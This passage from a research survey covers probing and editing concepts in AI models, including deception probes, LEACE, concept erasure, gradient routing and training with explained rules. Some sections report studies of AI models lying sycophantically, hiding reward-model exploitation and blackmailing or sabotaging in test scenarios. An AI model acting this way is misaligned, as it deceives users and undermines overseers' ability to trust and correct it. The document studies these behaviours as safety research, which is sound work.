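A probe may fail to transfer even if the model has a general representation of deception, because the probe may have learned something specific to its training examples. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this possibility in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe transferred well to the other kinds, but the probes mostly failed (AUC of about 0.55) on sycophantic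 lies, in which the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. However, a single probe trained on all the datasets worked well on all of them.

The probes also failed on a dataset where the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The researchers labeled true statements in it as lies because the user expected false ones. Under the traditional definition, a statement the speaker believes is not a lie, so the labels may be wrong.

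Ying and colleagues conclude that both general and specific truth directions exist. After removing several general directions from the activations, they could still find directions that worked for one kind of truth and hardly at all for the others. But a general direction may only be a sum of specific ones, just as a probe can detect a category with no common property by adding up six traits. Steering gave this view some support. On factual questions, most of the specific directions made a smaller Llama model favour correct answers more, while the general one had the opposite effect. The effects were small, and the questions tested knowledge rather than honesty.

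Training can also change how different kinds of lies relate to each other in a model. In the base version of the 70B model, probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74. In the chat version, the AUC fell to 0.62. A direction that works reasonably well for both sycophantic lies and other kinds in one version of a model may therefore stop doing so after more training.

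These experiments suggest that language models have several related representations of deception. If there were a single feature, it would be hard to explain the AUC of 0.13 for the denial of hazardous knowledge, or the failure on sycophantic lies. Luikham's 98% transfer and the one probe that works on all of Ying and colleagues' datasets are equally hard to explain if the representations are completely separate. They overlap most when the model gives a false answer to a direct question. Misleading truths and omissions matter just as much to someone who has lost money, but there is much less evidence about them.

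This conclusion is tentative because many of the test cases involve instructions or role-play. Smith and colleagues expect simple, reflex-like deception to use different mechanisms in different situations, and they leave open whether strategic deception has a common mechanism. The deception probes also come from open models released in 2024 and early 2025, which are much weaker than the best current models.

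Fraud would not match a single feature even if deception did. A developer might find a direction that is active whenever a model tries to persuade a customer with a statement it represents as false. The same direction could be active when the model plays a swindler in a story, and it would be just as active if the customer ignored the statement and lost nothing.

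## What mismatch does to targeted edits

If the developer removes that direction anyway, the edit could over-reach by damaging cases outside the category and under-reach by leaving cases inside it untouched. The model might write worse stories about swindlers while still defrauding customers with true but misleading statements. The expected damage depends partly on how the model's directions overlap.

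### The geometry of removal

Ablating a direction $v$ of length 1 cancels an activation's component along $v$. Let $w$ be the direction of some other concept, also of length 1, and let $c$ be its cosine similarity to $v$. If the input contains only this other concept, at strength 1, the activation is $w$. After the edit, the reading along $w$ falls from 1 to

$$w \cdot (w - c\,v) = 1 - c^2$$

If a concept's direction $w$ has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the removed direction, the concept loses 25% of its own reading. At a similarity of 0.3, it loses 9%. The losses add up when a developer removes many directions. Removing ten directions that are at right angles to one another, each with a similarity of 0.3 to $w$, reduces the reading along $w$ by 90%.

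The model may keep the information. Removing a single direction with $c = 0.5$ leaves a part of $w$ with length 0.87, and a new probe could recover the concept's strength from it if no other feature interfered. But the model's later layers were trained on the original activations, so they may respond as if the concept were weaker.

A targeted edit can also under-reach. If each kind of fraud has its own direction, removing the one for phishing leaves the others at full strength. Even if every fraud activates the same four directions equally, and those directions are at right angles to each other, a probe along their average still reads 75% of the original strength after the developer removes one of them.

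Developers can't always predict from meaning which concepts overlap. Gong and colleagues looked for pairs of SAE latents that have unrelated meanings but whose directions interfere strongly. To illustrate the effect, they steered a model along a latent for Beethoven while it completed a sentence about someone trying a new recipe. Models that were shown such pairs mostly failed to recognise any association. A developer who checks only related concepts for damage could therefore miss some of it.

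### Exact erasure with LEACE

A developer with labelled examples doesn't have to guess which direction to remove. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that removes all the information about a label that a linear predictor could use. The name stands for least-squares concept erasure. For an activation $x$, the edited activation is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\,W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

The formula first subtracts the average activation, $\mathbb{E}[X]$, from $x$. The matrix $W$ then rescales the difference so that activations vary equally in every direction, $P$ keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Finally, the formula subtracts this part from $x$. For a label with two values, such as "deceptive" and "honest", $P$ keeps at most one direction.

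After a LEACE edit, no linear predictor can do better than one that ignores the activation and always gives the same answer. This is true for every convex loss, including those normally used to train linear probes. The paper proves that this guarantee holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every label. Among all edits of this form that meet the condition, LEACE changes the activations least on average.

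LEACE's guarantee does not cover nonlinear predictors. Suppose honest replies have a value of 0 along some direction, while deceptive ones have a value of −1 or 1 equally often. Both averages are 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove. But a predictor that squares the value separates the two groups perfectly.

The guarantee also depends on the labels. If annotators mark every nude picture as unlawful because they can't tell who consented, LEACE is guaranteed to remove linear information about nudity, which is the wrong category. The guarantee also covers only the data that the developer used to fit the edit, so new examples may still contain some of that information.

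Even an exact edit makes a model's predictions worse if the model relies on the category. In one experiment, researchers used LEACE to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several language models. For LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An older method raised the error to 3.24, so LEACE did much less unnecessary damage. The paper leaves tests on narrower concepts to future work.

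Another experiment removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between how often it recognised women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But retraining the classifier on the edited representations raised the gap to 0.158. The edit made the average representation the same for women and men overall, which doesn't guarantee that the averages match within a profession such as nursing.

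### When the category goes with something worth keeping

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem is unavoidable whenever the erased attribute is correlated with something the developer wants to keep. An edit that makes the averages equal across the whole population must either destroy the linear signal worth keeping or leave linear traces of the attribute among cases that are otherwise alike.

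In their medical example, a hospital shares activations computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs. The hospital wants to hide which patients have a chest tube, since a tube reveals past treatment. Doctors use these tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so the two often appear together. Among 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, 88% of those with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

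Suppose a linear score for collapsed lungs is $d$ points higher for patients who have one. The average score is then $0.88d - 0.11d = 0.77d$ higher among patients with a tube than among the rest. LEACE has to make the two averages equal. If it keeps the difference of $d$ between sick and healthy patients within each group, it must lower the score of every patient with a tube by $0.77d$ relative to everyone else. A sick patient with a tube then scores only $0.23d$ above a healthy patient without one. This shift over-reaches, because it makes the score worse at finding collapsed lungs, and under-reaches, because an unusually low score among sick patients is now a sign of a tube.

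He and colleagues found that after LEACE, attackers could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. They also tried a variant that equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE, but it needs labels for both the tube and the diagnosis, and attackers can still use the diagnosis to estimate how likely a patient is to have a tube.

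Legal categories often correlate with lawful topics. Fraud usually concerns money, for example, so an edit that equalises the average activations of fraudulent and other text will probably also distort how the model represents money. A variant of the edit that treats such topics separately would require the developer to know beforehand which ones to separate.

### Erasing a cat

Image generators show what over-reach and under-reach look like in practice. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built a benchmark called EraseBench with more than 100 concepts, many of them chosen because they resemble one another. They erased a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4, asked for other concepts, and used CLIP to check whether the pictures showed what the prompt requested. The table gives the percentage of pictures that CLIP recognised after five methods had erased "cat":

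| Model | Cat | Kitten | British Shorthair | Tiger | Panther |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 84 |
| ESD | 14 | 29 | 47 | 94 | 42 |
| UCE | 47 | 73 | 64 | 90 | 68 |
| MACE | 7 | 31 | 45 | 86 | 45 |
| AdvUnlearn | 19 | 87 | 37 | 99 | 77 |
| Receler | 5 | 2 | 14 | 27 | 15 |

ESD fine-tunes the model away from the pictures it would make for the erased word. It cut recognition of the British Shorthair, a breed of domestic cat, from 90% to 47%, and of panthers from 84% to 42%. It therefore removed about half of each, although the developer wanted to remove only the Shorthair. Receler erased the breeds far more thoroughly but also erased most of the tigers. AdvUnlearn kept nearly all the tigers but also kept 87% of the kittens.

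Whether the lost panthers count as damage depends on what the rule means by "cat". EraseBench treats the panther as a different animal, which fits a rule about pets. Under a rule about the whole cat family, including panthers and tigers, Receler would be the most accurate of the five methods and AdvUnlearn would fail badly. The researchers can score the edits only after choosing a definition, and the word in the prompt doesn't show which one applies.

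The damage was mostly limited to similar concepts. CLIP still recognised every hot-air balloon and house after each edit, so a company that tested only unrelated objects would have missed the damage. Even pictures that CLIP recognised could have defects such as misplaced body parts. When people compared pictures of concepts the edits were meant to preserve, they generally preferred the original model's.

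EraseBench also includes prompts that describe a painter's style without naming the painter. After erasure with ESD, recognition of the erased painters fell from 72% to 15% when prompts named them, but only from 81% to 62% when prompts described their styles. Recognition of similar painters, which the erasure should not have affected, fell from 69% to 40%.

A developer can add similar concepts to the list of things to keep. When Amara and colleagues did this for animals similar to cats, the surviving animals looked better, but cats gradually reappeared. This would be expected if cats and tigers share much of their representation, because protecting what makes a tiger look right would also protect most of what makes a cat look right. The evidence consists mainly of sample pictures, so it doesn't show how steep the trade-off is.

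Making the edit stronger doesn't solve the problem either. *Empty SPACE* (2026) reports that raising UCE's erasure strength for Van Gogh did not remove the style effectively, and the pictures stopped matching their prompts.

### Erasing a general category

Laws usually name general classes, such as vehicles, and are meant to cover every member. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested whether erasing a class from a model also erases every member. They sorted 79 everyday objects into 11 general classes and wrote 64 prompts for each object, varying the size, colour and material, such as "small red metallic car". They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion.

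Erasing a general class from a model often did not remove its members. In six of the classes, narrower prompts got around the erasure in more than 80% of cases. For example, a model could still draw a car after "vehicle" had been erased. A company that erased only a statute's general term from its model could therefore leave most of the category intact, even if the term itself no longer worked as a prompt.

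On average across the tests, recognition of what the edits were meant to remove fell from about 92% to between 23% and 35%, depending on the method and the classifier. Recognition of what they were meant to keep fell from about 92% to between 53% and 68%. The edits removed more of the target than of the rest, but every method left some of the target and lost at least a quarter of what it should have kept.

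In some failures, the model also assigned properties to the wrong objects. After the researchers erased "couch", a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant, because the edit had removed the couch but left its colour in the prompt. A test that only checks whether the couch is gone would miss this error.

### What to put in the category's place

Many erasure methods redirect the erased concept to a replacement. For example, an engineer might map a painter's name to "painting". In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of replacement affects other concepts. They generated 500 pictures of each of 25 concepts in five groups, including dog breeds, vehicles and musical instruments.

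The researchers first replaced each erased concept with an empty prompt. Erasing the English springer spaniel removed it completely and also harmed the other breeds in the group, but most unrelated concepts hardly changed. Erasing one concept could harm another much more than the reverse. Every erasure harmed two concepts, the oboe and the bell cote (a small shelter for church bells), which the unedited model had drawn correctly only about 60% of the time. This suggests that edits aimed at something else do the most harm to the things a model draws least reliably, which tests on common objects would not reveal.

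The researchers then compared seven replacements for one concept in each group. A synonym did the least damage to other concepts but was the least effective at erasing the target. Unrelated words did about as much damage as an empty prompt. Apart from synonyms, the replacement that best preserved other concepts in all five groups was a closely related concept, such as another breed of spaniel. One likely reason is that the model needs a smaller change to draw one spaniel in place of another.

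This advice is useful for removing a particular breed but harder to apply to a legal category. The closest match to an unlawful picture may itself be unlawful or legally debatable. If a rule forbids spaniels, replacing one spaniel breed with another still breaks the rule, even though the edit would score very well on the benchmark. The replacement has to be close to the target in the model and clearly outside the legal category, and a method that measures only closeness can't guarantee that it is outside the category.

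### Editing with sparse autoencoders

The erasure methods in these tests of image generators alter the model without first identifying the features involved. An SAE might make the edit more precise if one of its latents fires on the unwanted concept and little else. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four SAE-based systems for removing objects from pictures.

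The latents located objects well, and as an image took shape, the regions they marked closed in on the horse or bird to be removed. Weak edits left the object partly visible, so the systems multiplied the latent's strength by a negative number to push the activation away from the concept. This step caused the trouble because it often produced activations with a length or pattern absent from the image generator's training. In two of the systems, nearly all the edited activations had lengths outside the normal range.

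A vision-language model detected artefacts, such as grey blobs or broken textures, in 43.1% to 61% of the edited pictures, compared with 1% to 2% of unedited ones. It probably missed many, because when 18 people judged a smaller set, they found artefacts in 90.7% of the pictures from one system, while the model detected them in only 39.5%. The usual benchmark didn't reveal the problem because it counts an object as erased when a classifier no longer recognises it, and a classifier may not recognise anything in a ruined picture.

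Cassano and colleagues then used the same latents only to locate the object. They replaced the activations in the marked regions with activations from elsewhere in the same picture, which are within the range the generator can handle. Artefacts fell to between 8% and 22.5%, and for three of the four systems the objects still disappeared in 85% to 94% of cases. With the fourth system, on the newer SDXL Turbo model, both versions of the edit removed the object only about 14% of the time. The replacement hardly reduced artefacts when the target was a dog or a person. The method works only for concepts that occupy part of a picture, so it can't target a painter's style.

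The best-known comparison for language models is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tried to make Gemma 2 models write about chosen concepts, and a language model judged whether each answer included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. On a scale from 0 to 2, steering with SAE latents scored 0.165 on average, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. An answer that failed completely on any of the three criteria received 0, so steering strong enough to add the concept still scored 0 if it ruined the answer's fluency.

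Part of the gap came from choosing the wrong latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguished latents that mainly respond to a concept in the input from those that mainly affect what the model writes. Descriptions based on activating text tend to favour the first kind. When the researchers kept only latents with a clear effect on the output, steering scores rose two- to threefold and became competitive with some methods that train on labelled examples. The result also suggests that searching descriptions, the usual way to find a latent for "fraud", is even less reliable than it seemed.

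Choosing better latents to edit may not prevent damage to a model's other abilities. Cassano and colleagues describe an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues changed SAE latents to make a language model refuse more harmful requests. The model became safer by the measures they used but did worse on unrelated benchmarks, and the decline occurred whichever latents they changed.

### A successful edit

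SAE latents have worked well for removing a misleading cue from a classifier. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell nurses from professors using a small language model's activations for short biographies. In the training data, every nurse was a woman and every professor was a man. The classifier learned to rely on gender, and its accuracy was only 24.4% on the worst of the four groups defined by gender and profession.

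In a method they called SHIFT, the researchers identified the latents that most affected the classifier's answers, read examples of text that activated each one, and switched off those that seemed to concern gender rather than profession. The edit raised accuracy on the worst group to 76.0% and required no biographies of male nurses or female professors.

LEACE could not have separated gender from profession with the same training data. The two always went together, so their labels were identical, and removing all linear information about one would have removed all linear information about the other. SHIFT could separate them because the SAE had learned its latents without the labels and people could then judge what each latent responded to. Those judgements defined the category.

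The task also made the edit easier to get right and to check. The classifier only chose between two professions, so an unusual activation could not produce a garbled sentence or an image of a grey blob. Missing a few gender latents mattered less than missing fraud latents would, since each missed fraud latent might leave a kind of fraud untouched. The researchers could also measure success against a clear label, which was whether the subject of a biography was a nurse.

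### Detecting a behaviour and controlling it

Editing can fail even when a probe detects a behaviour perfectly. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a user asks about something that doesn't exist and 0 otherwise. The model refuses to answer if the second is above 1 and answers otherwise. A probe on the first coordinate will classify every question correctly, but changing that coordinate will never cause a refusal.

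Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two with an AUC of 1.000, yet the model often invented an answer. When they took the difference between the average activations for invented and real places and added it to the model's activations, the model refused less often and made up more answers.

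They then built a direction for refusal from the model's output weights, using words that often open a refusal, such as "No" and "cannot". They compared it with a detection direction built from cautious openings such as "Unfortunately". The cosine similarity was 0.12, and in three other models it was between 0.13 and 0.20. The choice of words may account for most of this similarity, which Galeone and colleagues treat as a stable property of language models. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while one adds "It" and the other subtracts it. If the vectors for all the words had equal length and were at right angles to each other, this overlap alone would give a cosine similarity of 0.11.

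The researchers' main finding doesn't depend on that number. They found that the directions that were good at detecting invented places were poor at preventing invented answers. A mixture of the detection and refusal directions worked better. When the researchers turned the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction and tested it on 115 new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for more plausible ones. The model mistakenly refused only one of 55 real questions. These samples are small, and the same intervention had little effect on a larger Gemma model.

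Formatting was much easier to control. The model normally puts special marks around computer-readable text. A single direction in its activations predicted whether it was about to do so, and adding that direction stopped it every time, though the edit was only 0.6% of the activation's length. Formatting can change without affecting an answer's content, but refusing to name a capital depends on what the model knows. Most legal categories are more like the refusal.

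A developer can't predict from the angle between two directions whether an edit will work. Llama 3.2 1B had much the same angle as Gemma but refused every question about invented places, so it must have used some other route from recognition to refusal. A regulator who wants to know whether a company can control a behaviour would therefore need to see the results of interventions, not just a probe's accuracy or a diagram of directions.

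### Unlearning and legal aims

Even a technically successful edit may not produce the result that a law requires. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) make this case for generative models in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. They distinguish removing information from a model from suppressing its outputs, and argue that neither can stand in for the other:

1. In its clearest form, removal means retraining a model without certain examples, or approximating the result more cheaply.
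2. A model that has never seen those examples can still produce something similar, because it generalises from everything else it has learned.
3. Filters and fine-tuning can suppress such outputs, but the information may stay in the model.
4. Whether an output breaks a rule can depend on how someone uses it, which neither removal nor suppression controls.

The painter who objects to imitations illustrates the second step. A company could delete all her pictures from the training data and retrain the model from scratch, but the model might still learn her style from pictures by her students and imitators. It could then produce the kind of picture she objected to, one close to her own paintings, even though the deletion was complete.

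Data protection raises the opposite problem, because a chatbot that declines questions about someone may still hold that person's data. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between edits that guide an image generator away from a concept and edits that destroy its ability to produce the concept. Amara and colleagues note that erased concepts can often be recovered.

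The fourth step limits even an edit that destroys the ability. An accurate explanation of how invoice scams work can help an accountant spot one or a criminal run one. If a developer removes the model's knowledge of such scams, both lose that help. If the developer keeps the knowledge and blocks only requests that mention a criminal purpose, the criminal can leave out the purpose and send the same prompt as the accountant.

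Some laws, however, require less than a guarantee. The EU's ban on nudification systems requires reasonable safeguards, and the European Data Protection Board's test for anonymous models allows an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data. An imperfect edit can help a company meet standards like these, especially alongside filters and access controls. Cooper and colleagues likewise accept that unlearning can be one useful measure among several. A company that relies on unlearning would need to show how often the forbidden result still occurs in use, since the number of latents or training examples it removed doesn't measure this.

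## Ways to make the model and the category agree

All the edits described so far change a model that has already been trained. Better tools, such as SAEs with a built-in hierarchy or probes matched to a type of deception, can make it easier to find a category in such a model. Developers can also decide during training what a model learns about a category, or where it stores that knowledge. Other approaches don't need a unit for the category, and lawmakers can write rules that don't refer to a model's internals.

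### Filtering the training data

A model can't easily learn a subject that its training data leaves out. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. Language models trained without such text kept their general abilities and resisted attackers' attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens.

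*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a filter that removes individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. The experiments filtered out medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering was ten times more robust to adversarial fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method.

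Filtering removes knowledge that the model may need for legitimate purposes, including recognising what it should refuse. Earlier work found that models trained on less toxic language produced less of it but were harder to train to respond well to toxic messages. The token-filtered models could still be aligned on medical questions, so this problem isn't inevitable. A filtered model can also still use information that someone puts in the prompt, much as a nudification app can work from an uploaded photograph of a person who wasn't in its training data.

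Biology and medicine are easier to filter out of training data than fraud or deception because they are subjects. Text about fraud includes court reports and advice on spotting scams, and a model trained without it would be worse at warning users. Fraudulent text often looks like ordinary business correspondence, so it would be hard to filter out.

One advantage of filtering over editing is that a developer can look up extrinsic facts before training starts, such as which pictures came with a licence. But if an owner later withdraws permission, the developer has to retrain the model.

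### Routing a category into removable parts

Gradient routing offers a way to avoid that retraining. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed choosing which of a model's parameters learn from which examples. In ordinary training, every parameter $\theta_i$ moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error $L$. Gradient routing multiplies each step by a mask $m_i(x)$ that depends on the example $x$:

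$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, m_i(x)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. If the mask is 1 for a chosen group of parameters and 0 for the rest, only that group learns from the example. A developer can train only one group on everything labelled "virology" and delete that group after training.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) developed this into a method called GRAM, which adds a small module of extra neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next token, but training updates the module more often than the general weights.

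Researchers tested GRAM, which puts knowledge of a subject in a module that can be deleted, on a model with 800 million parameters. They trained it on 16 billion tokens of general data and about 40 million from each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed the subject nearly as well as filtering it out of the training data, and the removal held up against malicious fine-tuning. When they applied an unlearning method to a finished model instead, fine-tuning restored almost all of the knowledge. One GRAM training run produced five versions of the model that would otherwise have taken five runs. GRAM performed about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although larger models still had more knowledge of the removed subject than smaller ones.

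When Roland and colleagues took the labels off half of the data, filtering treated unlabelled virology as ordinary text and trained on it, whereas GRAM trained on it with all the modules switched on. GRAM removed much more of the subject than filtering did, which is the most useful result for legal categories.

A simplified calculation shows how unlabelled examples can end up in the right module. Let $a$ be what the general weights contribute to a prediction about viruses and $b$ what the module contributes, with both starting at 0 and $a + b = 1$ when the model has learned the subject. Labelled examples change only $b$, while unlabelled ones change both equally. If a share $s$ of the examples has labels, $a$ grows by $1-s$ for every 1 that $b$ grows, so training ends with

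$$a = \frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

With half the labels missing, $a$ is 1/3, so deleting the module removes two thirds of what the model learned. With filtering, the general weights eventually learn the whole subject from the unlabelled half. The module helps because it has learned from labelled examples to respond to the subject, so it also reduces the error on unlabelled examples and leaves the general weights less to learn.

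This depends on the unlabelled examples resembling the labelled ones. If annotators label phishing as fraud but always overlook fake invoices, the module may not respond to fake invoices. The general weights would then learn about fake invoices in full, and deleting the module would leave that knowledge in place. If the annotators also label pushy but lawful sales talk as fraud, deleting the module would remove knowledge of lawful sales talk too. Roland and colleagues removed labels at random, and they list non-random errors as an open problem. People who label legal categories are likely to make non-random errors, because they tend to disagree about the same debatable cases.

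Routing could still suit the painter who wants to be able to withdraw her permission. A developer could route her pictures to a separate module and delete that module when the licence ends. Nobody in these studies tried this with art, and a separate module for each of thousands of painters might be impractical. The model could also still learn her style from her imitators. GRAM is not yet ready for practical use. The researchers have yet to work out how to turn a model trained with it into an assistant, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, isn't sure it will ever use GRAM in a production model.

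### Building in named concepts

A module holds whatever the model learned from a set of labelled data, and nobody knows how it arranges this inside. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, go further and give each concept a unit with a name. The model first computes a score for every concept on a list and then works out its answer from those scores alone:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

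In one of their tests, the input $x$ was an X-ray of a knee, the concepts included bone spurs, and the answer $\hat y$ was the severity of arthritis. A doctor who saw that the model had wrongly detected a bone spur could set the score for bone spurs to 0 and get a corrected answer. The sarcasm classifiers that Parisini and colleagues trained also had to base their answers on named concepts.

This design lets a regulator know which unit stands for "fraud", but that unit can also carry other information. The labels require only that its score be high for fraud and low for everything else. A trained model could therefore give scams aimed at pensioners 0.90 and other scams 0.95, and its later layers could use the difference. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes that difference, but it may make the answers less accurate if the list of concepts lacks some that the task needs.

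A language model needs far more information than any list of named concepts provides, so its designers usually let it use information outside the list too. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025) describes text generators that combine named units with ordinary unnamed ones. Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in 2026, has tens of thousands of named concepts, a larger set of concepts that emerged during training, and a remainder that belongs to neither set.

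Information about a named concept can leak through the unnamed units. If the fraud unit adds 2 points to the model's preference for a fraudulent sentence and the unnamed units add 1.5, switching off the fraud unit still leaves a preference of 1.5 points. The 2025 paper's remedy is to train a classifier to find the named concepts in the unnamed units, and to train the language model to make that classifier fail. This removes only the information that particular classifier can detect. LEACE has a similar limit, because nonlinear predictors can still recover information after it is applied. To check for leaks, a developer should switch off the named unit, train a new and more powerful probe on everything else, and test whether the behaviour has stopped.

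Even a unit without leaks matches only the labels used to train it. With tens of thousands of concepts, other AI models have to do much of the labelling, so a unit called "fraud" may reproduce how one of those models labels fraud.

### Describing activations in sentences

A list of concepts, whether designed or discovered, is fixed before anyone examines a particular case. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list with ordinary language. Their system has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

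$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2\right]$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt. This resembles an SAE's reconstruction error, with a paragraph in place of a short list of active latents. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with descriptions earning a higher reward the more accurately the reconstructor can work from them.

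This objective does not require the descriptions to be readable or true. In early trials, some verbalizers began producing garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of what a language model would probably be attending to in a text. After this training, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to 60–80%. The unexplained variance could matter, because in the J-space experiments a small share of a concept vector's variance accounted for most of its effect on what the model reported.

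To check for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning. They also tested whether the descriptions were connected to behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with the word "rabbit", and this was in the description. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The model then stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house", but the edit worked cleanly only about half the time.

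The method did better than SAEs on one task that resembles the search for a general category. Anthropic had trained a model to exploit dozens of supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, such as a bias towards recipes with chocolate, and to hide this. AI agents had to discover what the model's habits had in common. SAE latents pointed to single biases but not to the general idea of exploiting the scoring system, which the method's sentences sometimes described. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that agents with these sentences but no access to the training data found the cause in 12% of runs, while agents with SAEs or conversation alone almost never did.

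Two things complicate this comparison. First, the SAE's training data contained none of the documents about the biases, whereas agents in an earlier study had succeeded with an SAE whose training data included them. Second, the verbalizer was a copy of the altered model, so it already had some knowledge of the biases in its weights and may not have gotten all of its information from the activation.

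Descriptions can also be wrong. For a passage on Korean history, the verbalizer named a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. The Decoder reports that roughly 64% of claims about general topics were correct, but only 24% of claims about specific details were. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking any single claim.

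Claims about what a model is thinking are harder to verify than claims about Korean history. In one case, a rigged calculator gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492 for a sum. The model reported its own correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An auditor who searched the descriptions for "deception" would still have flagged the case.

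Sentences can express a legal category's conditions and exceptions, which a single latent can't. But the verbalizer's wording depends on what it learned about human language, so the word "fraud" in a description doesn't show that the model separates fraud from lawful persuasion where a court would. The description also doesn't identify a lasting unit that a developer could remove. Writing 500 tokens about every activation is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the method to form hypotheses and checking them in other ways.

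### Teaching the reasons for a rule

A developer may not need to locate a category inside the model if training can teach the model to apply it well. The obvious method is training on many examples of correct behaviour, but the model may learn only how the cases resemble each other. Fuller's railway station example suggests also teaching the purpose of the rule, so that the model can treat a tired passenger differently from a man with a blanket.

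Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared the two methods at Anthropic. Their tests gave Claude Sonnet 4 a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after different kinds of training:

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
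| None of the special data | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI resists them and discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows show the same kind of decision in the same kind of situation, so the large difference between them comes from how the AI explained its decision. The result in the last row is more surprising because the AI in those examples faces no temptation and only gives advice. The model trained on them also did better in a broader audit than models trained on examples that resemble the test.

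The answers with reasons may also have been better in other ways. For the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19%. So the experiments support training on careful, well-explained answers, but they don't show that the reasons caused the improvement.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, models trained this way still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe, so they hadn't fully taken on Claude's character.

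Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic. Writing seven months later about the same company's models, Lindsey says alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that direct training on test-like cases generalized poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. But Lindsey's statement suggests that better explanations haven't solved the problem in general.

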